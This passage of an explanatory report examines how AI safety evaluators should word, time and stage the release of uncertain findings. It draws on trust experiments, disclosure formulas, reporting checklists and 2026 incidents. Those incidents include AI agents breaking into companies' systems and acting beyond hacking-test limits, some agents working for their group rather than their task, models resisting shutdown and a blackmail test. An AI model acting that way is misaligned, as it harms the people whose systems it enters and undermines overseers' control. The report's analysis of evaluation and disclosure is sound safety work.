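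These sentences mean that a number is imprecise, whereas "preliminary" means that it may change. The closest test of such a warning seems to be an experiment that Kerr and colleagues cite, in which some people read that an estimate of UK economic output was "likely to be revised as updated information becomes available". The warning had no effect on trust in the source. But official statisticians routinely revise economic figures, and readers may be less forgiving of a revision to a claim that an AI model broke into a company.

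A strong enough caveat can reduce trust in the source. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) describes a study in which a scientist said that 13% of people develop long COVID and added that the result was "of limited significance". People trusted this scientist less than one who didn't hedge, perhaps because the caveat left them wondering why he had mentioned the figure. Such cases appear to be exceptions. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combines 28 studies and finds no overall effect of communicating uncertainty on trust in the source. In 23 of the studies, it made no clear difference.

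### Trust after the finding changes

*When evidence changes* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to a failed safety evaluation. Its 800 participants saw a statement in which a fictional public health authority announced that a new COVID-19 vaccine was not linked to inflammation of the heart muscle. One version expressed no uncertainty. Another called the finding uncertain but gave no reason. The other two explained the uncertainty, either by saying that the estimate was imprecise or by saying that the authority had not fully accounted for all the patients.

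Participants rated the authority's trustworthiness before and after learning that new data did show a link. People who had read an uncertain version lost less trust than people who had read the confident one. Explaining the uncertainty did not appear to harm trust. In Undark's interview *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication*, Dries called the set-up "very artificial" and agreed that the sample, mostly young and educated, might not represent the wider population.

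Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, found much the same when the contradicting evidence came from another source. In November 2020 they asked 328 UK adults to imagine a government representative announcing a new vaccine. Half read that it was 60% effective. The other half read that it was between 50% and 70% effective and that the data did not allow a more precise estimate. All participants then imagined finding a more reliable international study that put the figure nearer 40%.

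The two groups trusted the representative equally after the announcement. After the new study, trust fell in both, but it ended 0.34 standard deviations lower among people who had heard the confident version. Their willingness to get the vaccine also fell more.

The true figure was outside the stated range, so the official who gave the range was wrong too, and the benefit can't have depended on the range being right. The experiment also can't show that the range caused the benefit, because the two announcements differed in other ways. The confident official promised that the vaccine "will significantly drive down the infection rate", while the cautious one only hoped it would. Participants may have penalized the confident official for breaking that promise as much as for not giving a range.

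Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, isolated the range better. They surveyed 2,165 people in the UK in December 2020 and gave most of them a manufacturer's estimate of either a vaccine's effectiveness or its rate of serious side effects. Some saw only the estimate, some also saw a confidence interval, and some saw the interval with an explanation of why nobody could be exact. The manufacturer then updated its figure to the worst value in the interval:

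| | First estimate | Interval | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 90% | 83% to 97% | 83% |
| Serious side effects per 10,000 people | 2 | 1 to 6 | 6 |

After the update on effectiveness, 84% of the people who had seen only the estimate said the vaccine was less effective than they had expected, compared with 61% of those who had seen the interval without an explanation. People who had seen an interval were also more willing to get the vaccine. For side effects, the difference in willingness was similar but not quite statistically significant. Seeing the interval mostly did not improve people's ratings of the vaccine's safety or effectiveness after the update.

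This experiment supports a plausible explanation for the other two results, that a range makes bad news less surprising. It didn't measure trust in the manufacturer, and somebody could be unsurprised by the news and still resent the company.

There is some similar evidence from outside health. Batteux and colleagues cite studies in which people had a higher opinion of intelligence analysts and financial forecasters who had expressed uncertainty before a forecast went wrong, although a study of geological forecasts found no difference. In *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, people worked with an artificial agent that advised them. Their initial trust in the agent was about the same whether or not its advice included a measure of uncertainty, but after the agent made an error, trust fell less if the advice had included one.

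### Evidence on the other side

Kreps and Kriner (2020), in *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science*, ran five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans and found that emphasising uncertainty in COVID-19 projections could erode trust in science in some contexts. In one comparison, described by Kerr and colleagues, people who saw a range for future deaths expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number.

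Kreps and Kriner also found that playing down uncertainty could raise support for science-based policy in the short term, but a later reversal in the projections could weaken that gain or even reduce trust. This agrees with the two-stage experiments.

A study of changed health advice suggests that a revision can itself reduce trust in the source. In *A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes*, Gretton, Meyers and colleagues (2021) reminded people of pandemic guidance on subjects such as masks, emphasising either that the advice had stayed the same or that it had changed. In the first study, with 300 people, reminders of change made scientists seem less expert and less trustworthy.

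In the second study, with 1,399 people, some participants first read a 98-word message. It explained that better evidence may replace the best evidence available now, and asked readers to imagine being a health official whose advice had to follow the science. These are the average ratings of public health authorities' trustworthiness, out of 7:

| | Reminders of consistency | Reminders of change |
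|---|---|---|
| No message beforehand | 5.17 | 4.80 |
| Message beforehand | 4.98 | 5.08 |

Reminders of change lowered trust without the message but made no clear difference with it. When the advice had not changed, however, the message lowered ratings of the authorities' expertise from 5.30 to 5.01. People who expect science to change may wonder why the advice has stayed the same.

The study had no group that read neutral reminders, so the gap of 0.37 points in the top row could mean that change harms trust, that consistency improves it, or both. Change does not always reduce trust. Gretton and Mastroianni describe an experiment in which new advice on how to take antibiotics did not reduce doctors' credibility.

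### Why the results differ

The wording of the message explains part of the disagreement. In several experiments, vague statements reduced trust more than ranges did. But Kreps and Kriner found that trust fell even when the message gave a range, so wording can't be the whole explanation.

The topic doesn't explain that loss well either. Kerr and colleagues also showed people a range for future COVID-19 deaths, at about the same stage of the pandemic, and trust in the source did not fall. But they asked about the people who had produced the number, whereas Kreps and Kriner asked about scientists in general. One disappointing projection might damage the profession's reputation without making the projection's authors look dishonest. However, van der Bles and colleagues also asked some participants about government statistics in general and found no effect.

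Politics may have mattered more. Kerr and colleagues ran their study of future deaths only in the UK, while Kreps and Kriner surveyed Americans during a fierce argument about pandemic policy. Kriner told PsyPost, in *Democratic criticism of COVID-19 models but not Republican criticism erodes public trust*, that public reactions might have changed in the few months since the surveys. None of these experiments varied the political setting while keeping the message the same, so politics is only the most plausible remaining explanation.

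The loss of trust also depends on who raises the doubt. In Kreps and Kriner's experiments, criticism of the science from Democratic politicians damaged trust more than criticism from Republicans, perhaps because people did not expect it from Democrats. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that sources generally seem less trustworthy when experts contradict one another than when they agree that something is uncertain. Gretton and Mastroianni cite a study of conflicting messages about red meat and cancer, where disagreement between researchers or findings reduced trust in scientists more than one source changing its advice did.

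If that holds for AI, an evaluator that corrects itself should lose less trust than one that waits for someone else to correct it. An argument like the one between Palisade and Google DeepMind's researchers could also make the whole field look less reliable, even when both sides are learning from it.

Timing resolves more of the conflict than any of these. The clearest evidence of harm from expressing uncertainty comes from before a revision, and the clearest evidence of benefit comes from after one. Whether uncertainty helps a source's reputation overall therefore depends on how likely the finding is to change. Suppose that expressing uncertainty costs c in trust if the finding stands and saves b if it has to be revised, and that the probability of revision is q. The source gains on average if:

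q × b > (1 − q) × c, which is the same as q > c / (b + c)

Batteux and colleagues' result gives a rough value of 0.34 for b. If a range reduces trust by 0.03, as van der Bles and colleagues found, including one brings the source a net gain in trust when the chance of revision is above about 8%. If a vague caveat reduces trust by 0.21, the chance has to be above about 38%. These thresholds combine experiments on different subjects and shouldn't guide decisions, but they show why a range can be worth including even when a finding will probably hold up, while a vague caveat may not be.

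### Readers who already have a view

An average effect near zero can also hide opposite reactions. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) asked about 600 Americans how safe they thought COVID-19 vaccines were. Participants then read either that the vaccines were linked to Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis, or that they were not. Half of each group also read that the evidence was uncertain, and why.

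Expressing uncertainty lowered people's trust in the information and its source when the evidence agreed with what they already believed, and raised it when the evidence contradicted their beliefs. The same thing happened in a second study, in which 1,001 people read about changes in extreme weather. The effect appeared on both sides of each issue, so it does not seem to be limited to vaccine sceptics or people who doubt climate change.

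Dries and colleagues think that uncertainty makes unwelcome evidence seem less at odds with a reader's beliefs, and welcome evidence less supportive of them. Van der Bles and colleagues had found no such pattern when they compared people with different attitudes to immigration. But their text gave only a migration figure, which people on both sides could accept without changing their minds.

Findings about dangerous AI models reach both people who think AI risks are exaggerated and people who are already worried. If the result carries over, a carefully qualified report that a model resisted shutdown would gain some trust in the first group and lose some in the second. A carefully qualified but reassuring report would do the reverse. An evaluator who looked only at its own followers' reactions could easily misjudge how its caveats affected trust. Dries and colleagues found no sign that expressing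 uncertainty pushed the two sides further apart, either in trust or in belief.

### Researchers who criticise their own work

People seem to forgive researchers who doubt their own results. Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer (2021), in *No harm in being self-corrective*, ran two studies in Germany with 702 people in all. In the second, participants read an interview with an invented psychologist about one of his earlier studies. He called the findings definite, called them preliminary and expressed some doubts, or said nothing about how sure he was. The ratings below are out of 6 and come from the 288 people in the main analysis:

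| | Findings "definite" | No comment | Findings "preliminary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 4.56 | 5.10 | 5.14 |
| Integrity and goodwill | 4.23 | 4.79 | 5.00 |
| Credibility of his future research | 3.63 | 4.24 | 4.28 |

The researcher lost a good deal of trust when he called his findings definite. Calling them preliminary brought no clear gain, since the small differences between the last two columns could be due to chance. The second study therefore suggests a penalty for overconfidence rather than a reward for modesty. The first study could not separate the two effects because it only compared a self-critical researcher with one who insisted that his work had no weaknesses.

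Admitting a blunder is harder than doubting an old result, though. Altenmüller and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a science blogger admitted overstating a finding. Readers thought the blogger was more honest and well-meaning but less expert. Stedtnitz and colleagues cite work in which retractions by news organisations made people's beliefs more accurate but reduced their trust. An organisation that admits a mistake may therefore look more honest but less competent. Which impression matters more will depend on what readers need from the organisation. A government choosing who should test a model for dangerous capabilities has good reason to care about competence.

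Promising to do better helped more than self-criticism did. In a separate interview, another fictional researcher discussed reforms such as publishing data and registering plans in advance. Participants rated his integrity and goodwill at 4.98 if he intended to adopt them, 4.38 if he was undecided and 4.03 if he refused. In the first study, promising some reforms earned as much trust as promising many. That is slightly worrying because it suggests that readers reward a promise without paying much attention to how much it covers. Participants could not find out whether the researcher kept his promise.

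### Companies, real events and repeated revisions

None of these researchers was selling anything, but an AI developer that reports on its own model has a product to protect, and readers may suspect that its caveats are meant to make a bad result look less serious. Gretton and Mastroianni describe the nearest evidence, a study about an acne medicine in which people found the source less credible when it gave the risk of side effects as a range instead of a single number. When the range was fairly narrow, a drug company still lost credibility but a local doctor did not.

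Stedtnitz and colleagues used a manufacturer as their source, and the intervals it gave did not make people less willing to take the vaccine. Companies can evidently express uncertainty without putting off their customers. The experiment did not measure whether they keep their reputation for honesty when the news gets worse. For now, the results on trust apply more readily to a public body such as the AI Security Institute than to Anthropic or OpenAI.

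A company may also find it harder to prepare readers for revised findings. In Gretton and colleagues' experiment, the researchers delivered the message about changing evidence. They note that people might dismiss the same message as an excuse if it came from the officials who were changing their advice, and suggest that someone else could deliver it.

Most of the revisions in these experiments also replaced a reassuring claim with a more worrying one. Anthropic's revised account of the break-ins fits that pattern, but METR's lower time horizons and the re-analysis of the shutdown tests do not. Gretton and colleagues note that people might be kinder to a source that had been too cautious at first. People might also conclude that the source had raised a false alarm, and pay less attention to its next warning.

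The experiments usually involved one revision, made minutes after the original claim. METR revised or qualified its time horizons three times between January and May 2026. Readers could take this as a sign of care or conclude that the numbers are never right. Gretton and Mastroianni know of no research on how repeated messages about uncertainty affect trust over time.

Surveys about real events can't fill the gap, but they give some idea of what people remember. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports on 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of these, about 91% blamed messages they could not understand, and about 61% felt that important information had been missing, including information about uncertainty.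 People don't always know why they distrust something, and the survey covered only those who were already hesitant. Still, more respondents complained of confusing messages than of missing information, so adding caveats they couldn't follow would probably not have made them less sceptical.

Trust is also an imperfect measure of success. Dries told Undark that the aim should be to deserve trust rather than to maintain it, because trust in an unreliable source does harm. In Batteux and colleagues' experiment, the official who gave a range kept more trust even though the range was wrong. An evaluator could exploit this by attaching a wide range to every result. Readers could not tell from a single announcement whether the range reflected careful work, but a public record of how often the evaluator's later figures fell inside its earlier ranges would let them judge.

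## When to release a finding, and to whom

An evaluator with an unfinished result can publish it now, finish checking it first, or tell a few people before publishing. The last option is a kind of staged disclosure, which means releasing a finding in planned steps. Staged disclosure is normal in computer security, where someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker before anyone else.

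The best time and audience for releasing a finding depend mostly on what people could do with it while the evaluator is still checking it, and on how much damage would remain after a correction.

### Publishing now or waiting

Suppose the checks will take three weeks. If the finding is true, publishing now prevents some harm that would otherwise happen in those weeks. Call this B. If the finding is false, a correction will undo some of the damage but not all of it, because people may already have spent money on precautions, and some will go on believing the claim. Call the damage that remains L. If p is the probability that the finding will hold up, publishing now is better than waiting when:

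p × B > (1 − p) × L, which is the same as p > L / (B + L)

In one hypothetical case, an evaluator sees signs that a model has broken into three companies' computers and copied their passwords, and the companies don't know. In another, an evaluator has a model's score on a chemistry benchmark, and no decision that depends on it is due for another two months.

| | Break-ins | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
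| Probability that the finding holds (p) | 70% | 90% |
| Harm prevented by publishing now, if it holds (B) | $300,000 | $5,000 |
| Harm left after a correction, if it doesn't (L) | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected gain, p × B | $210,000 | $4,500 |
| Expected loss, (1 − p) × L | $15,000 | $10,000 |
| Net result of publishing now | +$195,000 | −$5,500 |

The evaluator should publish the finding about the break-ins and hold back the benchmark score, even though the score is more certain. Reporting the break-ins is worthwhile even if there is only about a 14% chance that they happened, because the companies can change their passwords at once and a needless change takes little effort. The evaluator should publish the score only if it is at least about 95% likely to be right. A three-week delay would do little harm, but a wrong score could end up in other people's comparisons and stay there.

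Whether somebody is about to act on a finding matters more than what kind of finding it is. If a government planned to use the chemistry score next week to decide whether to allow the model on its systems, B might be $500,000, and the threshold would fall to about 17%.

The formula also works only if three weeks of checking will catch the error. If checking would catch only half of such errors, delaying the benchmark score would save $5,000 and cost $4,500, so it would barely be worthwhile. Anthropic spent about six weeks on its revised account of the Claude break-ins and still had to correct two facts the next day.

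B and L should include harm to everybody, which a developer may find hard to accept. After the backlash over the Claude blackmail test, a company could easily treat its own embarrassment as a reason to keep checking a finding. But if the finding is true, more checking only postpones the embarrassment.

An announcement usually contains several claims, and the evaluator can decide separately when to release each one and to whom. The three companies urgently need to know that somebody has their passwords. They gain little in the next three weeks from a theory about why the model took the passwords, so the evaluator can report the event and keep working on the explanation. But if the cause is something other people can fix, such as a common network setting that let the model out, other laboratories need to hear about it immediately.

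### Telling a few people first

Publishing a true finding can also do harm. Suppose that announcing the break-ins would let other attackers use the same hole before the companies closed it, at a cost of $100,000. Over the same three weeks, publishing is then worth:

0.70 × ($300,000 − $100,000) − 0.30 × $50,000 = $125,000

The evaluator could instead tell only the three companies. Some other firms would miss a useful warning, so suppose this prevents 90% of the harm that a public announcement would. If the finding is wrong, far fewer people will have heard it, so suppose only a fifth of L remains:

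0.70 × $270,000 − 0.30 × $10,000 = $186,000

Telling the companies first is now the best choice. They can also help the evaluator check the finding, since they have their own logs.

Private warning is much less useful for the benchmark score, which nobody can act on yet. The evaluator might still send it to an outside expert who could find a mistake, as part of ordinary review. In both cases, telling only a few people helps only if they keep quiet, and a leak could start a false alarm that the evaluator may not be free to correct.

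### False alarms and false reassurance

A finding that raises a false alarm makes people take unnecessary precautions and may make them pay less attention to the next warning. A finding that falsely reassures people makes them drop precautions they need.

False alarms are usually easier to notice than false reassurances. The developer whose model looks bad has a strong reason to look for a mistake, and so do the people paying for the precautions. Hardly anyone has the same reason to challenge a reassuring finding. A correction to a false reassurance may also come too late. A company that tightened security after a false alarm can relax it again, but nobody can recall a model after its developer has let the public download it.

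The formula gives a much higher threshold for reassuring findings. Suppose an evaluator is 95% sure that a model cannot help with a certain kind of attack. Announcing this three weeks early would save $100,000 in precautions. If the evaluator is wrong, people drop the precautions and an attack costs $5 million. The expected gain is $95,000 and the expected loss is $250,000, so the evaluator should wait until it is about 98% sure.

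That probably requires more evidence than failed attempts or a quick search for past incidents like the one that missed the fourth Claude break-in.

Early reassurance can be worth the risk when people are already alarmed. If a rumour has led companies to start replacing equipment, waiting three weeks to comment costs them money, and even a limited statement about what an expert has ruled out could save them a good deal of it. The evaluator still has to know enough to make that statement.

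### Two incidents in the summer of 2026

These cases from 2026 show what organisations released at each stage. In the last row, the companies have not disclosed the exact dates of discovery.

| Case | Discovery or first private notice | First public account | Later account |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (AISI) | 28 July: security alert | 4 August: what happened, with counts | 23 October: analysis of causes |
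| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 19 July: security alert | 21 July: preliminary findings | 26 August: full report and outside investigation |
| Anthropic's lattice results | 16 November: results go to cryptographers | 30 November: papers and expert assessment | – |
| Other cryptographic weaknesses | "In recent months" | 2 December: US government warning | 5 December: statement by Anthropic and OpenAI |

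The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its *Incident Report* a week after the alert that prompted it. AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken 19 actions outside the limits of a hacking test, in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

Before publishing, the institute told GitHub, the code-sharing site where much of this had happened. Together they removed what the agents had left behind and notified the GitHub users the model had interacted with. The institute also contacted other affected parties. By 4 August, the people most directly affected could already protect themselves, so the public report was mainly useful to other evaluators. The institute described its set-up, with open internet access and the developers' safety filters off, as common practice, so another laboratory could have been taking the same risk that week.

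AISI distinguished fairly well between what happened and why. It offered some contributing causes, including mistakes in its own task instructions, but wrote that these mistakes did not fully account for the behaviour. It could not be certain when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world, or estimate how likely such behaviour was elsewhere.

The fuller analysis took another eleven weeks. In October, AISI (2026) described the August report as a "first step" towards understanding the causes. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, used simulated versions of the test to study the question that the institute had identified as open in August. They found that the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. Anthropic published its own analysis on the same day. Its nine Mythos 5 runs plus the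 single GPT-5.6 Sol run match the August total of ten, so the original count still stood.

OpenAI had less control over its timing. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI traced the attack to its own models on 20 July and told Hugging Face and the public the next day. OpenAI (2026) called its findings preliminary and said it was sharing them to help defenders understand the attack and what models could now do. This fits the formula's case for early release, since other companies could use the information at once.

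Over the following week OpenAI added dated updates to the top of the same page. On 28 July it explained that the "pre-release model" in its first account was a research prototype that it had never meant to release. It also disclosed that its models had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and it named Artifactory, the software through which the models had reached the internet. On 21 July it had left out the name, though it said it had told the software's maker about the flaw. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that it would have been a failure to change the claims silently, but that dated changes like these are not a sign of one.

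Many people still thought OpenAI had disclosed too little. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more detail, and that OpenAI had promised a technical report but given no date. A few days later, Forlini (2026) compared OpenAI's disclosure unfavourably with Hugging Face's in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Hugging Face's chief executive called for "radical transparency", and OpenAI acknowledged that "speculative details" were circulating, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

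OpenAI may have had good reasons to hold back details it had not confirmed. But it could have given a rough date for the next instalment without revealing anything about the attack. That would have given readers some way to tell whether it was delaying those details or refusing to release them.

OpenAI published its full report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August, 36 days after the first disclosure. In July, the company had written that its security team discovered the activity internally. It now added that in late May an internal team had seen an agent getting forbidden internet access, but that the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July had not understood how far the activity went. The July statement was true of the 19 July alert, but a reader would have assumed that nobody at OpenAI had seen a warning sign earlier.

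OpenAI's first explanation of the event proved less reliable than its description of what happened. In July, it wrote that "all evidence" suggested the models were "hyperfocused" on solving their test. By August, it had found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and worked for the group instead. Defenders did not need the claim about focus in July, so OpenAI could have left it out with almost no loss to them. Anthropic's July disclosure had a similar weakness.

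### Cryptography: a quick assessment and a longer silence

Anthropic's release of its results on lattice cryptography shows how a short private stage can help. Lattices are mathematical structures that underlie new encryption standards, which should withstand future quantum computers. Anthropic sent its results to several cryptographers on 16 November and published them on 30 November. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of academic and other experts, released its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day.

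The main result was a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems, which many readers would have taken to mean that the new standards were broken. The panel explained that the attack would need vastly more computation against the current standards than known attacks. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few. The panel also expected somebody to improve the attack soon, so it did not present its reassurance as permanent.

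Three independent researchers confirmed to NPR that the attack worked in theory (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026). The public would have learned little about the danger from that alone because, as Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When*, a verified proof does not by itself establish what the result means for security. The panel answered that question within two weeks, and readers got the result and its practical significance together.

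But the secrecy had started to fail before then. Employees of AI companies posted vague hints on social media, and researchers claimed to have seen the findings, according to The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts*. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) describes how an Anthropic engineer shared a link to the page where the panel's statement would appear. People reasonably wondered why 21 experts had prepared a statement.

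The rumours were soon about RSA-2048, an older form of encryption that banks and websites use widely. The lattice papers were not about RSA-2048. By 30 November, Germany's cybersecurity agency was reviewing claims that somebody had broken it, although no AI company had confirmed them, according to The Straits Times' *German cybersecurity agency examines claim RSA-2048 encryption was cracked* (2026).

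The next few days made it less clear that this was a false alarm caused by a leak. On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the National Security Agency (NSA) separately told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to newer encryption. Paoletto notes in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that the agency did not specify which systems the discoveries affected.

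On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers. Because they did not name the affected systems, outsiders still cannot tell how accurate the RSA rumour was.

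Knodel concludes that people should have waited patiently for the lattice disclosure. She thinks speculation damaged trust in secure communications more than the mathematics had, and notes that even the existence of an expert panel started rumours. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, looks mainly at the undisclosed weaknesses and blames the silence, which he says outsiders filled with guesses. One chief executive advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic-curve encryption, another common kind, were both affected. A well-known security writer had heard that a particular elliptic curve was broken. A former NSA official thought everyone was reading too much into the warnings. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that experts took a similarly calm view.

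Soghoian worries that frightened organisations will replace their encryption in a hurry, which costs more than a planned change and can bring down important systems. Limited release carries this risk even if the finding is true.

Knodel's advice works better for the lattice results, which were published in full after a two-week wait, than for the undisclosed weaknesses, where nobody has announced when the wait will end. The agencies also had a problem that waiting would not solve, because it is hard to keep a flaw secret for long while giving precise advice about how to avoid it. Organisations need to know what to replace to protect themselves, but one expert had already guessed where the weakness lay from the NSA's list of methods to remove. Naming the systems that were safe would have narrowed the guesses further.

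### Three reporting tiers

Biological findings raise the same difficulty, since details that help a scientist check a result could also help somebody make a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on AI and biology proposes three tiers of disclosure, based on expert discussions and the early thinking of the Forum's member companies:

| Tier | Who gets the information | Examples |
|---|---|---|
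| 1 | The public | The question, general methods, main findings, public benchmark scores and limitations |
| 2 | Trusted researchers, agencies and other developers | Full descriptions of how an attack might happen, detailed methods and interpretation |
| 3 | Those responsible for dealing with the risk, such as the developer | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private test questions |

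The Forum considers two hazards. An information hazard is knowledge that could help someone cause harm. An attention hazard is the risk of drawing people's attention to a dangerous possibility they might otherwise have overlooked.

The tiers are defaults, and a test result can move an item from one tier to another. For example, evaluators should normally name the model they tested. But if the test exposed a weakness that could greatly increase biological risks, they may need to keep the name private, unless the public can already use the model. They can share a specific weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

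The brief also treats good and bad news differently. Some experts argue for more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to examine that claim and the details seem less dangerous to publish. When a model crosses a danger threshold, evaluators may publish little more than the overall level of risk. This difference is consistent with how harmful false reassurance can be. In a related request, the cryptographers' panel asked AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted, and how much effort they had put into each attack.

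The same rule makes corrections harder to assess, because the public would get less evidence the more alarming a finding is. If an evaluator later lowered a model's risk level from "high" to "medium", most readers could not tell whether it had found a mistake or reinterpreted the same data. Putting study limitations in the public tier helps a little, because an evaluator can at least disclose that a result depends on one small test. The brief deals mainly with who should learn what. Apart from the rule for fixed weaknesses, it gives little guidance on when to release findings, so an evaluator with an unfinished biological result has to decide the timing separately.

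### Whether limited release hides bad news

A developer that decides which of its results are too dangerous to publish can also withhold results that are merely embarrassing by calling them dangerous. Outsiders cannot easily detect this, because they would need to see the withheld results to check the claim.

OpenAI's incident gives this objection some support. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a 91-page outside analysis on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's own timeline runs from 12 May to 19 July, so readers depend on OpenAI for the account of the warning signs its staff saw in late May. OpenAI did publish that account, even though it was unflattering.

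Hugging Face already knew about the attack and had announced it, so OpenAI could have delayed admitting its role but could not have kept the incident secret. In contrast, when a company gets a bad benchmark result internally, no outsider knows about it. We also can't tell from the public cases how often developers have concealed something, because those are only the cases that were disclosed or discovered.

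It is useful to check whether a developer's reason for secrecy applies to everything it withholds. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to the weaknesses they found and are not publishing their methods. That makes sense, because attackers could use the methods. The companies are also withholding the exact dates of discovery, which is much harder to justify. An attacker might learn something from a date about how hard a weakness was to find, but probably not much, and the public needs the dates to judge the companies' statement that they reported the weaknesses "promptly".

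Outside experts are another check if they can speak publicly. The cryptographers' panel published its own view of Anthropic's lattice results and said it expected the attack to improve. Soghoian understands that the experts who know about the other weaknesses had to promise secrecy and could lose access to further information if they broke that promise. They may be giving the government excellent advice, but readers get no independent assessment from them.

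Limited release is easier to defend when it is temporary. In July 2026, Anthropic consulted outside academics, gave government and industry partners advance copies of another cryptographic finding, and coordinated with the designers of the affected system before publishing, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026). On 31 August, Anthropic described the security changes it had made after the Claude break-ins and said it would share a more thorough analysis "in the coming weeks", which it published nine days later.

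A developer can usually announce that a finding exists, roughly how serious it is, and when it will next report, without revealing anything an attacker could use. If the developer misses that date, people know to ask why. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed on 5 December that the weaknesses existed and roughly how serious they were, but they set no date for publishing the rest.

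## How to write a finding so that it can be revised

An evaluator who expects to revise a finding has to word the first version so that one part can change without the rest. If a headline combines what a model did with a guess about why, withdrawing the guess will look like withdrawing the observation too. Some existing reporting standards help with this, although most were written for other purposes.

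### What the STREAM standard covers

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a checklist for reporting benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. A high score on the checklist means that a developer reported its tests clearly, not that the tests were good or that the model is safe.

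Several of the criteria would make a later correction easier:

- The exact version of the model. Without it, a reader can't tell whether a new result contradicts the old one or concerns a different version, as happened with the two versions of Claude Mythos Preview.
- The safeguards that were on, and the prompts and tools that the testers used. If another team gets a higher score with better tools, readers can see why.
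- The number of runs and the uncertainty in the score.
- The results that would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and the evidence that would prove the developer's conclusion wrong. Developers should also disclose whether they wrote these conditions down in advance, since otherwise they could move the threshold after seeing a bad score.
- Any notable disagreement about what the results mean. If the developer's reading turns out to be wrong, the alternative is already on record.

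Other criteria mainly help people understand the result today. A comparison with human experts shows whether a score is high, and a sample question shows how hard the test was. Developers should also report how long they had to interpret the results before releasing the model, so that readers can judge whether they rushed. A prediction of how the next models will score is meant to help governments prepare, but it also gives readers some idea of when the finding will go out of date.

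ISED also recommends this for evaluations in general, with a confidence interval for almost every score. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a second model that scores 87 may be no better. An evaluator who publishes the intervals doesn't have to issue a correction if the two models swap places on a new set of questions, because nobody had good reason to rank them. But, as with METR's time horizons, the interval doesn't account for mistakes in the code.

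### What three company reports left out

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report, but only 8 were met fully by any report. No single test came close to meeting 16. The best-documented test in the Gemini report met 5 of the 19 criteria that applied to it, and the best-documented test in the Claude report met 11 of 23.

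None of the reports met the other seven criteria. None described concretely what would prove the developer's conclusions wrong, which was the criterion most relevant to revision, and none gave full details of how the testers had prompted and equipped the model.

The companies published these reports in spring 2025, before the checklist existed, and all three graders had helped write the checklist. The graders chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time and let the companies comment on the grades. The results therefore give a fair picture of good practice in early 2025, but they don't show what developers do now.

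One case in the o3 report shows how recording the format of a test can limit the damage from a misleading result. OpenAI had tested o3 and its predecessor o1 on problems in virology experiments, using a version of the test that asked for a single correct answer to each question. Both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model has to pick out every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Because OpenAI had named the format it used, the 59% scores still stand as results on the easier version, and only the inference that o3 was no better has to be withdrawn.

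More broadly, McCaslin and colleagues criticize company reports because many don't explain how the test results led to the company's judgement of the risk. That also makes correction difficult. Suppose a report lists six low scores and concludes that the model is safe to release, and one of the scores turns out to be wrong. If the company needed all six to be low, its conclusion no longer holds. If it relied mainly on one of the other five, little has changed. Unless the company explained its reasoning, outsiders can't tell which is true, and the company can claim whichever suits it.

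### Results with and without safeguards

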